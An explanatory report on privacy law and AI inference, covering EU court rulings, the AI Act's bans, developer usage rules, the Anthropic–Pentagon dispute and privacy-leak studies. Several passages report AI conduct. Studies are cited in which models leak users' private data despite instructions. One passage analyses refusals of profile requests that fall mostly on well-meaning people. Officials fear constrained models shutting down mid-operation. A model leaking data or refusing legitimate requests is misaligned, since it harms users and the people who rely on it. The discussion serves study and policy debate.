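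Limits on data collection make it expensive again to watch everybody. They do little to protect a woman when a shop infers her illness from strangers' purchases, because the shop can learn the pattern without her data.

Limits on joining data apply to records that an organisation already holds. Under a 1988 law, US agencies that compare computer files to check people's benefits must first sign a written agreement, and they must verify a match independently before cutting anyone's payments. The verification rule makes sense when fraud is rare, because most of the people flagged may be innocent. But the law mainly covers benefits and federal payrolls, and Congress did not design it for an agency looking for people to deport.

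The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from combining a person's data across their services without consent. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because people who refused consent could use Facebook and Instagram only by paying for a subscription. Even a clear rule can be broken through carelessness, as when ICE failed to delete every copy of the Medicaid file.

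### Rights over inferences

People usually have more control over the facts they supply than over what others infer from them. In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt complained that European law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data. A woman can make a bank correct her address, for example, but may not be able to make it correct a forecast that she will default, because nobody can yet show that the forecast is wrong.

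Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". It would cover important inferences that invade someone's privacy or could damage their reputation, and that are hard to verify. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

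The person could then challenge the result. This contradicts Mainz's Inference Principle, which lets anyone draw any conclusion from facts they obtained legitimately. Reliability is the easiest of the three conditions to test, but a shop whose pregnancy predictions were nearly always right would meet it. A rule about reliability alone might encourage the shop to gather more data. The other two conditions would have to stop the shop, and they depend on someone's judgement about which inferences are acceptable.

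In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman argued that American privacy law focuses on the relationship between a company and the people who give it data. Machine learning adds a third group, the people about whom the company draws conclusions using other people's data. They may never have dealt with the company or agreed to anything, so better consent forms would not help them. She wants the law to consider all three groups and which organisations have the data and computing power to make such inferences.

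The EU's Court of Justice has instead extended existing law. EU law gives extra protection to data that reveal matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Lithuania required people who ran publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. In *OT* (2022), the Court held that publishing the name counted as handling sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. In 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

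This reasoning needs a limit, but neither ruling sets a probability at which an ordinary fact becomes sensitive. A partner's name is nearly conclusive evidence of sexual orientation, but most clues are far weaker. If buying a brand of tea counts as health data because sick people buy it slightly more often, then so does almost everything a shop records about its customers, and rules meant for hospital records apply to grocery receipts. If one weak clue doesn't count but twenty together do, European judges have adopted a mosaic theory and will face Kerr's questions about counting.

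Two other rulings deal with scores. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids companies to make fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, unless the person explicitly consents, the law authorises the decision or a contract makes it necessary. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the chance that a person would repay, and that the bank made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a rejected customer could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan. The ruling also helps against correlated error, because it applies the rule to the agency, whose mistakes can reach many lenders.

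*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand. Telling her how different facts about her would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

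The GDPR's rule on automated decisions can apply when software refuses someone a loan, but not when a bank manager refuses the same person on a hunch. EU law therefore treats some machine predictions as a separate problem, though that doesn't prove they do a new kind of harm. The right to an explanation helps only people who know that a company has made a decision about them, so a customer who is never shown a cheaper offer has no reason to ask for an explanation.

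### Bans on particular uses

The EU's AI Act forbids some uses of prediction. These bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Subject of the ban | What the Act forbids | What can remain legal |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Distorting people's behaviour through deception, or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm | Manipulation that costs the person little |
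| Social scoring | Rating people by their behaviour or personality, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | A credit score based on relevant financial facts |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality | Support for a human judgement already based on facts linked to a crime |

The ban on manipulation is the only one of the three that mainly targets a difference in power. It probably would not cover the chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored e-books, because the ban requires significant harm and choosing a slightly worse book does not meet that standard. Yet a company could gain a great deal by making ten million people slightly worse off. The Act lets regulators consider harm to groups, but they would still have to show that the harm was significant.

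The word "solely" weakens the ban on crime prediction. A police force could argue that the ban doesn't apply because its model also uses arrest records, or because an officer reviews every result. Such a review can be a weak check. In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials reviewed high-scoring applications without knowing why the scores were high.

The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Privacy International says that Britain, which is outside the EU, also exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules. As a result, some of the organisations that hold the most data face some of the weakest limits.

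Rules on individual pricing mostly require disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required most sellers that set prices using a customer's personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A federal judge had rejected retailers' argument that the law violated their freedom of speech. The EU has required a similar notice since 2022. Under both rules, sellers don't have to reveal which facts they used or whether another customer would pay less, so shoppers still can't find out the usual price.

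Legislators in several other states have proposed bans on personalized pricing. A ban would restore a price that everyone can see, but some customers would pay more, probably including most of ZipRecruiter's customers.

### What developers tell their models to refuse

A developer can build limits into an AI system and can also set rules for its customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids customers to use its agents to track people "without notification or consent". Customers also may not compile profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". An archived version of Anthropic's policy banned predictive policing and social scoring by name. When Anthropic later reworded its rules on law enforcement, it wrote that it still restricted "surveillance, tracking, profiling, and biometric monitoring".

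Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. But the company adds that it has "some models built for specialized uses that don’t fully fit this constitution".

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". That rule resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning about the FBI's rap sheets, which were not public as collections even though each entry was. OpenAI also told its models not to write material designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, though they may write general political arguments.

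Such rules could address all three differences, and a developer can change them much faster than a parliament can change a law. But the developer can weaken them just as fast, and a customer who dislikes them can go to a competitor. The rules also hinder legitimate users. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance had left law enforcement agencies feeling stifled.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

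In 2026 the US Department of Defense disputed one of these limits with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

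Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that AI could turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person’s life", and that the law had not caught up. His argument applies the mosaic theory to data the government has bought. Anthropic also worried that Claude might be unreliable and collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

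The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use its product. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

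Officials also feared that the software might fail in the middle of an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael about an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that the questioning raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

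The spokesman and Amodei could both be right about the law if they meant different things by "mass surveillance". Tapping everyone's phone without a warrant is illegal, so the Pentagon would have lost nothing by agreeing not to do it. But much of the analysis of location data bought from brokers may be legal, and a clause allowing all lawful uses would permit whatever is. A promise to obey the law also leaves officials free to draw almost any inference from data they lawfully have.

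Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and Amodei refused the day before. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it. She found that Anthropic could not access its models once the Pentagon had installed them, and that the government had continued to negotiate with the company despite portraying it as a saboteur. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

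In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered sabotage, not openly stated restrictions, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

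On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

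The lawsuits were about how the government punished a supplier, so neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI to profile Americans from purchased data. The restriction was also weaker than the dispute might suggest. Lin's order describes it as purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. By June, officials had completed about two-thirds of their move away from Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk, so its restrictions were mattering less.

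Those who sided with the Pentagon could fairly object that nobody elected Anthropic to decide how far the government may watch its citizens. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court, but its article *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) also argues that company limits are no substitute for privacy laws. A statute would bind every supplier, so the government could not escape it by switching suppliers.

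### Whether models respect the limits

Researchers have tested whether language models handle a fact according to the setting in which someone shared it, as contextual integrity requires. For example, if colleagues discuss a surprise party before the guest of honour joins a meeting, a model that writes up the meeting for her should leave out the party. In 2023 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in situations where people would not have, and ChatGPT did so 57% of the time.

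Models can also recognize a privacy norm and still break it. In 2024 Yijia Shao and colleagues gave models access to a user's private messages and assigned them tasks such as writing an email. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 in 39%, even when told to protect privacy. The models did much better when the researchers only asked them whether sharing the information would be acceptable.

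Small leaks of personal information can add up as a model performs more tasks for the same user. In 2025 Mireshghallah and another team gave models a memory of a fictional user's life and had them perform many tasks for that user. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the details in a setting where they did not belong after one task, and 9.6% after 40 tasks. The figure rose to 25.1% when the model attempted each task five times. A test with one task per user would have found almost no leaks. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a test of any model with a long memory should cover many tasks.

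All three experiments tested whether a model repeats a fact it already has. There is less evidence on whether models refuse to work out new ones. When Robin Staab's team asked models to infer Reddit users' personal details in 2023, only Google's refused a noticeable share of requests, about one in ten. Lermen and colleagues report 22 "refusals or abstentions" among the 33 scientists their agent tried to identify. That count includes abstentions, which may only mean that the agent failed to find the answer, so the refusal rate could be anywhere from zero to 67%. Determined users can also evade safeguards, so a high refusal rate in an experiment may overstate how well people are protected.

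Most people who look someone up mean no harm, so a high refusal rate isn't enough. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a profile comes from a stalker, and a model refuses 90% of stalkers and 5% of everybody else. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 90 from stalkers and 4,995 from other people, so about 98% of its refusals would fall on people who meant no harm. Ten stalkers would still get their profiles. To measure both kinds of mistake, researchers should give a model matched pairs of requests, one from somebody with a good reason and one from somebody without.

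### Rules for more capable systems

As AI agents improve, legislators or developers could adopt stricter rules.

One possible limit would forbid an AI to compile a dossier on a private person without authority, such as the person's consent or a warrant. This would restore some of the practical obscurity that people lose when anyone can order a dossier for $100. It would also hinder journalism, because a property developer who bribes a mayor may be a private person until a reporter exposes him. A chatbot could exempt journalists only if it could recognise them, and identifying them by government licence would give officials power over the press. Researchers who test how well AI can find people would also need an exemption.

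The rule could also make some people less safe. A woman about to meet a stranger from a dating site has a good reason to check whether he has been violent, but she doesn't need his medical history or his sister's address. A narrower rule that covered only home addresses, health, relationships and similar facts would therefore hinder her less, and probably most reporters too. It would still have to allow for news stories about those facts, such as a minister's secret marriage to a contractor.

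Another rule would forbid anyone to use a person's predicted weaknesses against them. It addresses the difference in power, and could apply even where the harm to each person is too small for the AI Act to cover. Honest advertisers would probably lose little, since information about the individual added little to persuasion in the largest experiments. The words "against them" matter because a betting company has to predict which customers are addicted before it can stop sending them free bets. Researchers would need permission to test manipulative systems on volunteers.

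The models in Marcus Williams's experiment learned to identify susceptible users from conversation alone, so a user's weakness might not appear in any file. Inspectors would therefore have to examine results, such as whether people with gambling debts receive more offers than similar people without them.

A duty to disclose inferences to the people they concern would help those people find mistakes. California already imposes a version of this duty. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business covered by its privacy law must disclose the inferences in a consumer's profile on request, including those it generated itself. However, few people know which companies to ask.

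Automatic disclosure would reach more people but cause more trouble. A bank would warn fraudsters that it suspected them, and a reporter might have to reveal an unfinished investigation to its subject. A patient might learn of a probable illness that she had chosen not to know about. Medical researchers using anonymous records would have to re-identify people to tell them anything. Companies would have to store each inference under a person's name, creating the sort of file that privacy rules are supposed to prevent. A more practical rule would require disclosure only when an inference leads to a decision about someone, and would allow delays for investigations.

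Limiting the number of people profiled would most directly address the difference that scale makes, but such a limit is hard to design. A service with 50,000 customers, each allowed 100 profiles a year, could still profile five million people a year. A limit on the whole service would prevent that, but it would also prevent useful work. The AI that warned Taiwanese doctors about dying patients had to read the heart traces of everyone in the trial, and the reporters who exposed offshore companies through the Panama Papers in 2016 searched more than 11 million documents full of names.

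The number of lookups could instead determine how much approval someone needs. The Regulatory Review describes model legislation under which police who start with a place or a search term must get a judge's approval at each stage as they narrow their search to particular people. An AI service could similarly require no approval for a single ordinary lookup, a written reason for a hundred, and an independent review for a hundred thousand. Hospitals and newspapers could have their own reviewers, so they would not need the government's permission. Review would slow urgent work, such as tracing everyone who ate contaminated food, unless the rule let investigators start at once and justify the search afterwards.
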